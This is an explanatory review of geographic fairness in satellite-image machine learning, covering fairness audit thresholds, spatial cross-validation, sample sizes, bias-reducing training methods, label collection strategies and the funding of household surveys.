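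Part of the jump could be an artefact, because random error in π tends to enlarge |πᵢ − πⱼ|, which can't be negative. The comparison is fair only if the threshold includes the same effect. The data were also averages for ZIP codes, each classified only as having a white majority or not, so boundaries had shaped the data before the method was applied. The estimated surface ranged only from 0.5 to 0.73, so the test mostly compared areas with more and fewer minority residents, not minority areas with white ones.

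The threshold matters because even a fair system scores above zero. By chance, some people in minority areas will do worse than their peers elsewhere. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated cities of 800 residents in which they knew whether the decisions were fair. They aimed to flag 5% of the fair systems, but a threshold borrowed from another population flagged up to 21.0%, while one recalculated for each city flagged 3.4% to 6.2%. Larger samples made the borrowed threshold relatively worse.

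An auditor must also say how much variation between neighbourhoods a fair system may show. Job markets and flood risks differ from place to place for reasons unrelated to discrimination. An audit that allowed no variation flagged 15.9% of the fair systems. An audit that allows any geographic pattern will never flag anything, because discrimination against a minority can follow the pattern of where its members live. Jafta and colleagues want the regulator to fix the permitted variation before anyone looks at the outcomes, since an auditor who chose it afterwards could obtain almost any verdict.

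With these precautions, the audit caught only 22.4% of the unfair systems in the main simulation, down from 27.4% with the borrowed threshold. If half of all systems were unfair, about 87% of the systems it flagged would be unfair, but a system that passed would have only a 55% chance of being fair. Passing the audit at this sample size is therefore almost no evidence of fairness.

Few satellite datasets allow a test like this, but its lesson about thresholds still applies, because a worst-group score that would be alarming for cities in one country may be normal for deserts in another.

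### Does a spatial score track the people affected?

Location can stand in for race or income, but Saxena and colleagues object that studies of bias between places seldom check whether it does. They cite Sacharidis and colleagues, among others, for proposing a purely spatial test without showing that correcting the bias it finds would help a protected group. Saxena and colleagues add that American law doesn't forbid decisions based on location alone, so a purely spatial finding may carry little legal weight.

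A score that compares accuracy across neighbourhoods can miss a large accuracy gap between groups of people. Suppose every neighbourhood of a city is 20% minority, and a model is right about 90% of majority households and 40% of minority households in each. Its accuracy is 80% in every neighbourhood, so any such score is zero despite the 50-point gap between the groups.

Saxena and colleagues recommend measuring the protected group directly, before and after any correction. Kondmann and Zhu could do something close to this because their Indian data recorded each village's share of scheduled castes and tribes. Where no such data exist, a spatial score can still help find places to investigate, but it shouldn't be the evidence that a group has been harmed. For the boundary problem, Saxena and colleagues advise reporting results for several plausible sets of regions and sizes, which takes little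 extra work.

### Where the test points come from

All of these methods assume that the test points accurately reflect the model's errors. That depends on how researchers chose the points.

Developers commonly use cross-validation, in which they split the labelled points into parts and test on each part in turn after training on the others. If they split the points at random, test points will lie near training points that resemble them, and the results will overstate accuracy in unsampled areas, as Rolf and colleagues warned. Spatial cross-validation avoids this by holding out whole geographic blocks or discarding training points within some distance of each test point.

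Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue that this overcorrects. They took an existing map of forest biomass for an area of 928 by 1,642 kilometres in the Amazon and treated it as the truth, so that they could calculate a model's real error everywhere. They then drew 500 grid cells as training data, estimated the error in several ways, and compared the estimates with the real figure. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the cells:

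| Way of estimating the error | Training cells spread over the whole area | Training cells in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random sample of 500 cells | Correct on average | Correct on average |
| Random cross-validation | Nearly correct | Too optimistic |
| Spatial cross-validation | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |

In one experiment, spatial cross-validation was too pessimistic because it tested the model only at places at least 350 kilometres from its training data, while much of the map was closer. The experiment covered one variable in one region, and it measured average error over the whole map, not differences between places.

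Random and spatial cross-validation suit different questions. If a government has surveyed fields in every province and wants to fill the gaps between them, testing on large held-out blocks would make its model look less accurate than it is. An aid agency that plans to use a Kenyan model in Somalia, without Somali labels, should hold out whole countries, because a random split would give it almost no information about the model's accuracy there.

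How the test data are split can reverse a finding of bias. In Zhang and colleagues' Chinese land-cover tests, rural areas scored higher under a random split, while urban areas scored higher when whole districts were held out.

When rural labels come from a few clusters, random splits can also make rural accuracy look higher than it is, and so make the gap with well-sampled cities look smaller.

The best solution, shown in the table's first row, is a new sample in which every place has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Developers can also take equal numbers of points from cities and countryside to measure both equally well, then weight the two results by area to get the overall accuracy. Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report general agreement that such a sample is ideal, but no agreement on what to do in the common case where there isn't one.

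*Navigating challenges in spatial machine learning* (2026) recommends designing the cross-validation to match the area the model will map. It also advises blanking out areas that the training data don't represent and reporting accuracy only for the rest. This avoids overstating accuracy but can hide bias, since the blank areas will tend to be the places with few labels. A model could look equally accurate everywhere because its developers had removed the places where it was likely to do worst. Developers who follow this advice should also report where the blank areas are and how many people live there.

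No way of splitting the data can measure a model's performance in a country with no labels. Holding out Kenya shows how well a model performs there without Kenyan training data. Using that result to estimate performance in Chad assumes that Chad is about as different from the training countries as Kenya is, and nobody can check this without labels from Chad.

### How many test points are enough?

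Small groups produce large gaps by luck. If a model's true accuracy in a group is p and the test has n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

About 95% of the time, the measured figure will be within two standard errors of the truth. For a model that is right 80% of the time:

| Images in the group | Margin of error | Average worst score among six equally good groups |
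|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 70% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 75% |
| 400 | ±4 points | 77% |
| 1,600 | ±2 points | 79% |

The last column shows why the worst-group score needs particular care. If all six groups have 25 images and the model is equally accurate in every group, the lowest score will still be about ten points below the true accuracy on average. The gap between the best and worst groups will be about 20 points.

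Prithvi's seven-point drop on EuroSAT was measured on a dense-forest group of 25 images. Each image accounted for four percentage points, so the drop amounted to fewer than two images. A researcher would need about 1,100 images in each group to detect a real difference between 80% and 75% accuracy four times out of five. About 80 per group would be enough for a difference between 80% and 60%. Most regional test sets can therefore reveal only very large gaps, and a finding of "no significant difference" from a small test set is weak evidence that no gap exists.

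The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but images from the same valley are not. Suppose the 25 images include five from each of five valleys, and the model's successes within a valley have a correlation of 0.3. The 25 images then carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 16 points to about 23. Adding images from a sixth valley would reduce the margin more than adding images from the first five.

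Training also adds randomness. Xie and colleagues trained the same model twice to recognise tomato fields in the Central Valley. The overall F1 scores were 0.573 and 0.572, but the model did well and badly in different places each time. A gap between regions in one training run may therefore be due to chance. Training the model several times and averaging the regional scores would reveal this, though the cost may limit developers of large pretrained models to repeating the final adaptation.

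## Can a model be trained to work evenly across places?

Developers can narrow the accuracy gaps between places by changing how they train a model, usually by a few percentage points and often with little loss of overall accuracy. But no method has worked best for every model and dataset, and a model trained to be evenly accurate across one set of regions can still be uneven across another.

### Giving some errors more weight

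Group reweighting multiplies each training error by a weight that depends on its group. Hossain and colleagues use a version that starts from

weight of group g = (1 ÷ p_g) ÷ (average of 1 ÷ p over all groups),

where p_g is the group's share of the training data. With 90% urban labels and 10% rural ones, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8. Each rural error then counts nine times as much as an urban one, so the two groups have equal influence. Reweighted training would therefore reject an adjustment that corrects two urban predictions in every hundred but spoils ten rural ones, which ordinary training would keep.

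The smallest group isn't always the one where the model does worst. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), the method therefore scores the model on each group's validation data, which developers hold back for tuning, and sets

new weight = old weight × (1 + α × (average score − group's score) ÷ average score).

It then rescales the weights to average 1. If the model scores 93% in cities and 63% in villages and α is 0.5, a rural error goes from counting nine times as much as an urban one to about 11 times as much.

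Too strong a correction can make results worse for the worst-performing group. In tests with Prithvi-EO-2.0 on EuroSAT, the worst-group score was 83.72% with standard training, 84.35% with the correction strength α at 0.5, and 82.38% with α at 0.8. On MMEarth20K, the strongest setting also gave the worst group a slightly worse result than no correction.

In *Optimizing Crop Type Mapping for Fairness*, Gorbunov (2024) grouped farm parcels by size rather than region and tested a loss that penalised errors on small parcels more heavily.

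GroupDRO goes further and tries to lower the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It gives each group a share of the training weight and repeatedly updates it:

new share = old share × exp(η × group's loss) ÷ (sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose two groups start with half the weight each, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.1. After 20 updates, the group with the higher loss has 83% of the weight.

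This helps if the loss is high because training has neglected the group, but wastes effort if the group's images are ambiguous or mislabelled. Similarly, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024) note in *Referee-Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Locational Fairness* that some individual samples are so difficult that a model can hardly improve on them without getting much worse on others. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) add that GroupDRO is often unstable and sensitive to how developers define the groups, and that strong reweighting can harm precision on common cases. Their own method uses a similar exponential update to decide how often to sample each group, but ends with uniform sampling so that the model can recover on the common cases.

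### Changing the learning rate region by region

Xie and colleagues wanted accuracy to be even across many sets of boundaries at once. The usual approach adds a penalty for unfairness to the training loss. This works poorly for maps, because training handles data in small batches that rarely include every region. F1 also changes in jumps, so the penalty has to use an approximation of it. Their two-level scheme keeps fairness out of the loss:

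1. Train an ordinary model until it stops improving, and record its average score across regions.
2. Pick a grid at random from a list of 24, each with up to five rows and five columns.
3. Score the current model in every cell of the grid.
4. Set a separate learning rate for each cell. The learning rate controls how strongly the model's weights respond to errors.
5. Train for an epoch with these rates and repeat, changing the grid every ten epochs early on and every epoch near the end.

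Cells that match or beat the ordinary model's average get a learning rate of zero. The others get

rate = normal rate × (cell's shortfall − smallest shortfall) ÷ (largest shortfall − smallest shortfall).

Suppose the average is 0.60 and four cells score 0.84, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.43. The worst cell gets the full rate and the cell at 0.55 gets a fifth of it. The cell at 0.58 is below average but gets nothing, because the formula measures each shortfall relative to the smallest one.

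The team tested this on their crop map of California's Central Valley, which covers about 6,700 square kilometres. They trained on a random 20% of the locations and tested on 60%. The table shows the overall F1 and how far the cells' F1 scores lay from the average, in points, across the 24 grids:

| | Overall F1 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.572 | 5.7 |
| Unfairness penalty in the loss | 0.566 | 5.5 |
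| Two-level scheme, one grid of four rows | 0.542 | 5.6 |
| Two-level scheme, all 24 grids | 0.573 | 4.6 |

The full scheme reduced the unevenness by about a fifth without lowering overall accuracy. That result uses F1 scores that weight each crop by how common it is. When every crop counted equally, the unevenness fell by about two-fifths, from 3.8 to 2.3 points, and the overall F1 hardly changed. The scheme started from an ordinary trained model. Enforcing fairness from the first epoch instead lowered the overall F1 to 0.507.

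Performance is harder to even out across finer grids. *Learning with Location-based Fairness* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 99 grids with up to ten rows and ten columns. The distance fell by only 12%, again with almost no change in overall F1. Training on only the finest grids had trouble converging and gave poor results on both coarse and fine grids.

In these experiments the training locations were scattered over the whole map, so the model had seen data from all parts of it. Chen and colleagues, who include several of the scheme's inventors, tested it on places left out of training. They divided the same area into patches about 2.6 kilometres wide, trained models to recognise walnut orchards on half of the patches, and tested them on the other half. Every model could first adjust to each test patch using labels for 5% of its pixels. The table gives averages over 90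 small test areas, and the spread is the standard deviation of F1 between patches:

| | F1 | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.679 | 0.132 |
| Two-level scheme | 0.645 | 0.129 |
| Meta-learning | 0.717 | 0.123 |
| Meta-learning with a learned referee | 0.711 | 0.113 |

The two-level scheme's advantage almost disappeared in new places, and its F1 was lower than with ordinary training. This was still a mild test, because the new patches were in the same valley.

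Meta-learning trains a model on many small sample regions so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The learned referee is a second, smaller network that sets the learning rate for each patch. It uses the patch's features as well as the model's score there, so it can learn to lower the rate on patches where the model is unlikely to improve. About half of the reduction in spread came from ordinary meta-learning, which has no fairness goal. The team proposed the referee as a successor to the two-level scheme, so it had an interest in the comparison. The method also needs a few labels from each new place.

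### Gains that depend on the boundaries

Training for fairness on one grid mostly helps that grid. In the Central Valley test from 2024, a model trained for even accuracy across four rows also became more even across two, three and five rows, but improved little on most other grids. The modifiable areal unit problem therefore affects training as well as measurement. Suppose training changes the accuracy in four equal strips of a map and ends with the pattern from the earlier example:

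| | Accuracy in the four strips | Overall | Gap between halves | Average distance of strips from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80%, 70%, 70%, 60% | 70% | 10 points | 5 points |
| After | 90%, 50%, 50%, 90% | 70% | 0 points | 20 points |

A developer who trained for equal halves would have succeeded completely, while the differences between strips grew fourfold.

He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sailing in the Location-Based Fairness-Bias Sphere*, deliberately trained models to look fair on chosen grids while making accuracy as uneven as possible on another. The models' overall F1 stayed close to that of an ordinary model. For each pair of grids, the algorithm checks whether the two goals require the same change in an area, such as raising its score, and trains only where they mostly do.

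In the Central Valley, the manipulated models were about as fair on the chosen grids as models trained without manipulation. Hiding bias elsewhere became harder as He and colleagues protected more grids. With two or more protected, the 4×4 target grid was sometimes less biased than under ordinary training. This supports training on many grids, as Xie and colleagues did.

Hiding bias in a single cell was easier, because a developer can leave the cell's data out of training or change its labels. In Kalimantan, in Indonesian Borneo, He and colleagues changed one cell's labels for a model that maps oil-palm plantations. The altered model mapped much of the oil palm in that cell as forest, although the F1 for the whole area stayed about the same. Someone using the map to track deforestation would miss those plantations.

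In the Indonesian data, training for even accuracy on two grids also made accuracy even on a third, probably because the plantations look much the same throughout the area. This evenness is likely to carry over less where the land varies more, as it does among California's crops.

### Pretraining that hides the urban-rural difference

The methods above need task labels from every group. Zhang and Chunara (2022), in *Mitigating Urban-Rural Disparities in Contrastive Representation Learning with Satellite Imagery*, instead change the pretraining. This step needs no land-cover labels, only a label marking each image as urban or rural.

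Contrastive pretraining makes two altered copies of an image, for example by changing the colours, and trains the encoder to give the copies similar features and other images different ones. This training does not prevent the encoder from learning features that differ between urban and rural areas, such as paved roads with lane markings. A model that relies on these features may miss a winding dirt road.

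Their method, FairDCL, adds a penalty for such features:

total loss = contrastive loss + α × (sum over layers of the information about urban or rural status).

To estimate how much information about urban or rural location each layer holds, a small network learns to tell whether a set of features is paired with its true urban or rural label or with a random one. If it can do so easily, the features reveal the label. These small networks are updated 20 times for each update of the encoder to keep the estimate accurate. Penalising only the final layer left much of the information in earlier layers, which mapping models also use.

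They pretrained encoders on satellite images from three Chinese cities and from Slovenia, froze them, and trained a land-cover model on top with a small labelled set. The scores are intersection over union, averaged over five runs:

| | Worse of the two groups | Gap, relative to the worse group | Average of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, ordinary pretraining | 0.498 | 16.5% | 0.539 |
| China, FairDCL | 0.508 | 12.7% | 0.540 |
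| Slovenia, ordinary pretraining | 0.205 | 15.0% | 0.220 |
| Slovenia, FairDCL | 0.217 | 7.6% | 0.225 |

The gap roughly halved in Slovenia and shrank by about a quarter in China, with no loss of overall accuracy. The absolute changes are small, since the lower-scoring group gained only about one point in each case. FairDCL also had smaller gaps than the three other bias-reducing methods tested, and it kept this advantage when one group was about twice as large as the other in the pretraining data.

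Zhang and Chunara tested FairDCL only on images from the same areas as the training images. But in the earlier Chinese land-cover tests, villages fell far behind only in districts that were not in the training data.

### Removing location from finished features

Hossain and colleagues propose a cheaper method that leaves the pretrained encoder unchanged. Biome-Orthogonal Linear Probing removes the directions in which the average features of ecological groups differ, then trains the output layer on what remains. For an image with features z in group g, the new features are

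ẑ = P(z − μ_g + μ₀), where P = I − UUᵀ.

Here μ_g is the average of the features in group g, μ₀ is the average of those group averages, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. The columns of U are the main directions in which the group averages differ from μ₀. The method finds them with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table of numbers into its main patterns. With G groups, there are at most G − 1 of these directions.

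Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per image, and they average (2, 5) in the desert and (8, 5) in the forest. Then μ₀ is (5, 5), and the groups differ only in the first number. A forest image with features (7, 6) is shifted to (4, 6), and P then sets the first number to zero, giving (0, 6). Every image then has a zero there, so the output layer can't use that number to tell desert from forest.

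The method needs an image's group at prediction time only if it removes fewer than all G − 1 directions. In that case, users can look up the group from the image's coordinates on a map of biomes. If the method removes all the directions, P deletes the whole difference between μ_g and μ₀, so the result doesn't depend on the group. In the example, applying P directly to (7, 6) also gives (0, 6). Hossain and colleagues removed all the directions in their main tests, so those models don't need group labels at prediction time. Reweighting, GroupDRO, the two-level scheme and FairDCL use group labels only during training.

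Removal can hurt because location carries real information about land cover. If the first number in the example measures greenness, it separates forests from deserts, but it also separates trees from bare ground within a single image. The tests on MMEarth20K, where the model labels every pixel, fit this explanation. The scores for Prithvi-EO-2.0 fell with each direction removed:

| Directions removed | Overall score | Worst group |
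|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.99% | 33.75% |
| 1 | 46.83% | 32.48% |
| 2 | 45.92% | 31.84% |
| 3 | 44.78% | 31.26% |
| 4 | 44.07% | 30.85% |
| 5 | 43.31% | 30.64% |

Prithvi's output has 1,024 dimensions, yet removing only five directions from it lowered the score on MMEarth20K by almost five points. But on BigEarthNet, removing two directions raised the worst group's score from 46.12% to 50.27% and the overall score from 60.09% to 62.75%. One possible reason is that MMEarth20K covers the whole world, and some of its classes, such as snow and flooded vegetation, occur mainly in certain biomes. BigEarthNet covers only Europe, where the biome may be less predictive of the label.

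Chen and colleagues found a similar drop in performance with another removal method, which trains a second network to predict an image's location from its features and trains the model to make that prediction fail. F1 fell from 0.679 to 0.646, and the spread between patches stayed the same. FairDCL may have avoided this drop because it acts during pretraining, when the encoder can still learn other useful features to replace those it loses. Nobody has compared it directly with removal from an encoder that has already been trained.

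### Three models, four datasets and no consistent winner

Hossain and colleagues tested reweighting, GroupDRO and feature removal on three foundation models with frozen encoders. The table shows the worst-group score in per cent, averaged over three training runs, with the best result in each row in bold:

| | Standard training | Reweighting | GroupDRO | Feature removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi-EO-2.0, EuroSAT | 83.72 | **84.35** | 84.34 | 84.34 |
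| Prithvi-EO-2.0, BigEarthNet | 46.12 | 48.04 | 46.82 | **50.27** |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0, MMEarth20K | 33.75 | 34.76 | **37.16** | 30.64 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0, South African crops | 18.47 | **19.81** | 19.09 | 19.38 |
| SatMAE, EuroSAT | 74.45 | 81.46 | **89.71** | 76.63 |
| SatMAE, BigEarthNet | 41.33 | 42.68 | 41.45 | **43.07** |
| SatMAE, MMEarth20K | 30.78 | **32.74** | 31.74 | 30.27 |
| SatMAE, South African crops | 18.07 | **19.23** | 18.43 | 18.44 |
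| DOFA, EuroSAT | 79.88 | **88.27** | 87.61 | 76.80 |
| DOFA, BigEarthNet | 37.90 | 38.25 | **38.74** | 36.18 |
| DOFA, MMEarth20K | 27.64 | **28.54** | 28.15 | 28.31 |
| DOFA, South African crops | 19.91 | **21.91** | 19.20 | 20.53 |

Reweighting improved results for the worst group in all 12 rows, GroupDRO in 11 and feature removal in eight. The consistency of reweighting's gains is better evidence for it than their size, which was two points or less in ten rows. The two large gains were both on EuroSAT, where the worst group is tiny. The rows also share test images, so they are not independent. Reweighting lowered overall scores little, if at all. For Prithvi, the change was between −2.0 and +0.4 points.

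GroupDRO sometimes lowered other scores by more than it raised the worst group's. On BigEarthNet, it raised DOFA's worst-group score by 0.8 points but lowered the overall score by 4.7. On the same data, it raised Prithvi's worst-group score by 0.7 points but lowered the score on seasonal forest, the largest group, by ten.

GroupDRO's best result on a reasonably large test group, a rise in the worst-group score from 33.75% to 37.16% on MMEarth20K, also involved a trade-off. Prithvi's desert score rose by five points, but its scores on the other five groups fell by 0.1 to 3.0 points, and wetland became the worst group. The average of the six group scores barely changed, from 41.0% to 40.9%. The worst-group score alone can't show whether the trade-off is worthwhile, because that depends on what people use the map for.

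The gap between the best and worst groups can widen even when the worst group's score rises. On EuroSAT, feature removal raised Prithvi's overall score from 90.98% to 93.42%, but nearly all of the gain went to the two groups that were already ahead, so the gap widened.

Developers can't tell in advance which method will suit their model, so they have to compare several on validation data. That comparison is unreliable when groups are small. BigEarthNet's validation set has only 17 dense-forest images, so a single image could change which method looks best for that group. On this evidence, mild reweighting is the safest starting point, because it has only small drawbacks and never lowered the worst-group score at the setting Hossain and colleagues chose.

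## Does collecting labels in neglected places help?

Extra labels from a neglected place usually help most when the place has few or none, and each further label helps less. Where developers collect labels can matter more than how many they collect. But more labels don't always close a performance gap, because some groups gain nothing from more examples of their own, and some images don't contain the information that the labels describe.

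### What one more label buys

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a model's error in a group with a formula:

error in group ≈ A ÷ (labels from the group)^p + B ÷ (all labels)^q + C

Researchers estimate A, B, C, p and q by training the model on samples of different sizes. A large A means the group needs labels of its own, as villages might if their roofs look unlike those in cities. A large B means labels from anywhere help, because the model is still learning things that all places share. C is the error that remains however many labels developers collect. If p is 0.5, halving the part of the error that depends on the group's own labels takes four times as many of those labels.

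Suppose that A is 1, p is 0.5, and B and C are zero, so that the error is 1 ÷ √(labels from the group). Nine-tenths of the map is urban, and the developer can afford 1,000 labels:

| Urban labels | Rural labels | Urban error | Rural error | Average over the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| 812 | 188 | 3.5% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| 500 | 500 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Moving 88 labels from cities to villages cuts the rural error by more than a quarter and slightly lowers the average error. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if groups are equally hard to learn, the label mix with the lowest average error gives small groups a larger share of the labels than their share of the population.

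Splitting the labels equally between cities and villages helps the villages most but raises the average error. It also doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. If villages were harder to map, with an error of 2 ÷ √(labels) compared with 1 ÷ √(labels) in cities, the developer would need 800 rural labels and 200 urban ones to make the two errors equal.

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on photographs, skin images, book reviews, online courses and census records, but none of the groups were places. The average error hardly changed across a wide middle range of group mixes in the training data, while the errors of individual groups often changed a lot. In the two image datasets, the average error rose sharply once a group supplied less than 10% to 20% of the training images. Reweighting helped most when a group was scarce, but a better mix of data helped more.

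They also tested whether a small pilot sample could be used to plan a larger one. They fitted the formula to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then used it to choose the mix for new samples of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. The chosen mixes gave a lower error in the worse-performing genre than equal or proportional shares did, without raising the average error. But over ten repeats with different pilots, the recommended share of one genre in the largest sample ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A ministry that plans a national survey from a small pilot should therefore treat such a formula as a rough guide.

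### Groups that gain nothing from their own labels

More data from a group doesn't always improve accuracy in that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on 11 mixes of two groups, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data constant. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

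The researchers tested three common explanations for such differences and found that neither a group's scarcity in the earlier training data, the model's initial accuracy on the group, nor an uneven mix of classes within it reliably predicted whether the group would gain from more labels. The distance between the two groups in the pretrained model's features did predict the gain. An output layer trained on city roofs should work in villages too if the encoder gives rural and urban roofs nearly the same numbers, but it needs rural examples if the numbers are very different.

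Alloula and colleagues did not test maps, but a developer can run a rough version of this check cheaply with satellite images, by comparing features from labelled and unlabelled regions before paying for fieldwork. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the theory compares examples with the same true label, and two regions' features could differ because they grow different crops.

Adding labels from elsewhere can also make a model worse, which the formula doesn't allow for. When Rolf and colleagues removed one study's 7,401 images from a set of 16,965 skin images, the model's score for classifying images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Goyal and colleagues also found that adding American fields to 50 Indian fields per crop made an Indian crop map worse.

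### A model from elsewhere and a few local labels

Old local data can be a better starting point than foreign data. Zheng and colleagues trained their satellite model, Tempov, on Malawi's 2008 census and then adapted it with a 2016 household survey. With 144 survey locations, a tenth of those available, Tempov was about as accurate as other foundation models that used all of them. Its accuracy kept rising as the team added the rest, but more slowly.

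A small number of labels worked much less well for measuring change. With full censuses from the start and end of a decade, Tempov predicted changes in wealth with an R² of 0.69 in Malawi and 0.46 in Mozambique. With the recent census and only 5% of the earlier one, the figures fell to 0.31 and 0.29.

Zheng and colleagues also applied a model to African countries that had supplied no training labels. It still ranked places well, with a squared correlation above 0.65, but its estimates of the level of wealth were less reliable, which matters to any programme with a fixed poverty line. Local labels are therefore useful even in a country where a model trained on other countries ranks places well.

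Crop maps may also need local labels where yields are low. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) warns that its models may not transfer to low-yielding farms, where there is less plant growth to see. It suggests combining labels from neighbouring countries with a small local sample, but does not test this.

### Choosing sites on a budget

Travel makes some labels much more expensive to collect than others. Togo's agriculture ministry surveys about 2,000 households a year and wants to use the answers to train a satellite model. *Mapping on a Budget* (Betti, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) studies where the ministry should survey a few extra households.

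They simulated the choice with dense existing data from Togo, India and the United States. Each simulation began with a clustered sample from a few regions: 500 points from two of Togo's five regions, 2,000 from ten Indian states, or 100 from five American states. It then added more clusters, which cost more in regions the first sample had missed. The image features and the simple regression model stayed the same throughout.

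Their method chooses the sites that maximise

U = −½ × Σ (group's share of the population ÷ √(group's labels)) − ½ ÷ √(all labels),

without exceeding the budget. This is the error formula again, with p and q set to 0.5. The groups were either administrative regions or clusters of images that look alike. The table gives the R² of the final model, averaged over ten runs:

| | Before | More of the usual sampling | As many clusters as possible | Random clusters | Balanced by region | Balanced by image type |
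|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, soil acidity (budget 1,000) | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| India, consumption (budget 2,000) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| US, population density (budget 500) | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| US, tree cover (budget 500) | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

In Togo and India, buying the most clusters for the money was the worst strategy, because the cheap clusters were in regions already covered by the model's training data. In Togo, more of the usual sampling gave an R² of 0.15 whether the extra budget was 200, 500 or 1,000. Most of the gain came from spreading the sites out. Random clusters did nearly as well as optimised ones, and many of the differences between them were within run-to-run variation. In the United States, the choice of sites hardly mattered at these budgets.

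The advantage of optimised sampling in Togo shrank as remote regions became more expensive to sample, since the same money bought fewer labels. Betti and colleagues recommend balancing by image type in Togo because it did consistently well across budgets and travel costs. They report accuracy for the whole country, so their results don't show whether the gap between well-sampled and neglected regions closed.

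An earlier test in Togo did look at regional gaps and found no clear benefit from targeting. Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, used phone records and a survey of 4,595 households to predict which people were poor. They simulated collecting the survey in rounds. Some strategies picked the people the model was least certain about, and others favoured the regions where it did worst. Across 50 simulations of each strategy, none clearly beat random selection on overall accuracy or on accuracy in the worst region.

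The two studies are compatible. Soman and colleagues drew from a survey that already covered the whole country, so even a random sample reached every region, whereas Betti and colleagues started with whole regions missing. Adding data from missing regions seems to help more than refining a sample that already covers every region, although the studies also used different data and predicted different things.

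It is still an open question whether developers should instead sample by wealth, so that rich and poor places are both well represented. The University of Twente's *Gaming the Grid* proposes a master's thesis comparing sampling by socio-economic conditions, image features and distance.

Each extra label improves accuracy less as the sample grows, whatever the collection strategy. In Aiken and colleagues' phone-data study of four countries, accuracy rose rapidly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed and more slowly up to at least 4,500. Extra labels remained most useful in samples of similar people, such as residents of a few cities, where the model has to learn finer distinctions.

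### Labelling African fields

Many collection efforts have people annotate images, which avoids travel but makes errors more likely. *A region-wide, multi-year set of crop field boundary labels for Africa* (2024) describes 42,403 labels drawn on 33,746 satellite images taken between 2017 and 2023. On test sites used to measure label quality, annotators scored an average of 0.75 for total field area, 0.33 for the number of separate fields and 0.05 for the position of field edges. These labels can probably teach a model where farmland is, but they are a weak basis for measuring the size of a smallholder's plot.

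Other African datasets are much smaller. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025) used 400 training points, an average of 50 per country, to test its model on cropland in eight countries. For each point, trained annotators looked at an image from every month of the growing season.

Developers can sometimes supplement a small set of labels with rough ones from existing maps. In *Weak Labeling for Cropland Mapping in Africa*, Hacheme, Zaytar and colleagues (2024) trained a cropland model with 33 human-made labels and got an F1 of 0.53. They then took rough labels from sources such as global cropland maps, cleaned them by grouping similar parts of the images, and added examples of non-cropland, which raised F1 to 0.84. The method required no new fieldwork, but it depends on maps that may be poor in neglected regions.

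Roscher, Rußwurm and colleagues (2023) argue in *Better, Not Just More* that label quality matters more in smaller datasets, where each error has more influence. A few hundred careful labels from a neglected district may therefore be a better use of a labelling budget than several thousand hasty ones.

### When the image lacks the signal

No number of labels can bring the error below C in the formula. Labelling thousands of small huts, for example, doesn't make them visible in ten-metre pixels.

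Aiken and colleagues found that phone records predict some outcomes much better than others. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.20 to 0.59 for an index of household assets, but 0.04 to 0.17 for food security and −0.01 to 0.03 for income. Surveying more people is unlikely to help much with income, because the records seem to contain almost no information about it. Satellite images may have a similar limitation for soil acidity, since even the best sampling in Togo produced an R² of only 0.23. A small pilot can reveal this problem early. If accuracy stays near zero as the pilot grows, the money is better spent on different images or on measuring the outcome directly.

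### Who pays for the surveys

The Demographic and Health Surveys, which supply the labels for many poverty maps, lost their main funder in early 2025. In *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee, Abdel Ghany (2026) reports that the US government cancelled a contract worth about $237 million that was due to run until 2029. The cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including work already in progress in 25 countries.

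The Gates Foundation gave $39 million, which runs out in June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The money keeps the existing data online and pays to complete interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 countries. At the end of August 2026, the programme was still looking for new donors. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), an account of a meeting of researchers and funders in May, is somewhat more encouraging, reporting six new datasets in six months and 15 surveys under way. A United Nations task force plans to propose long-term solutions in March 2027.

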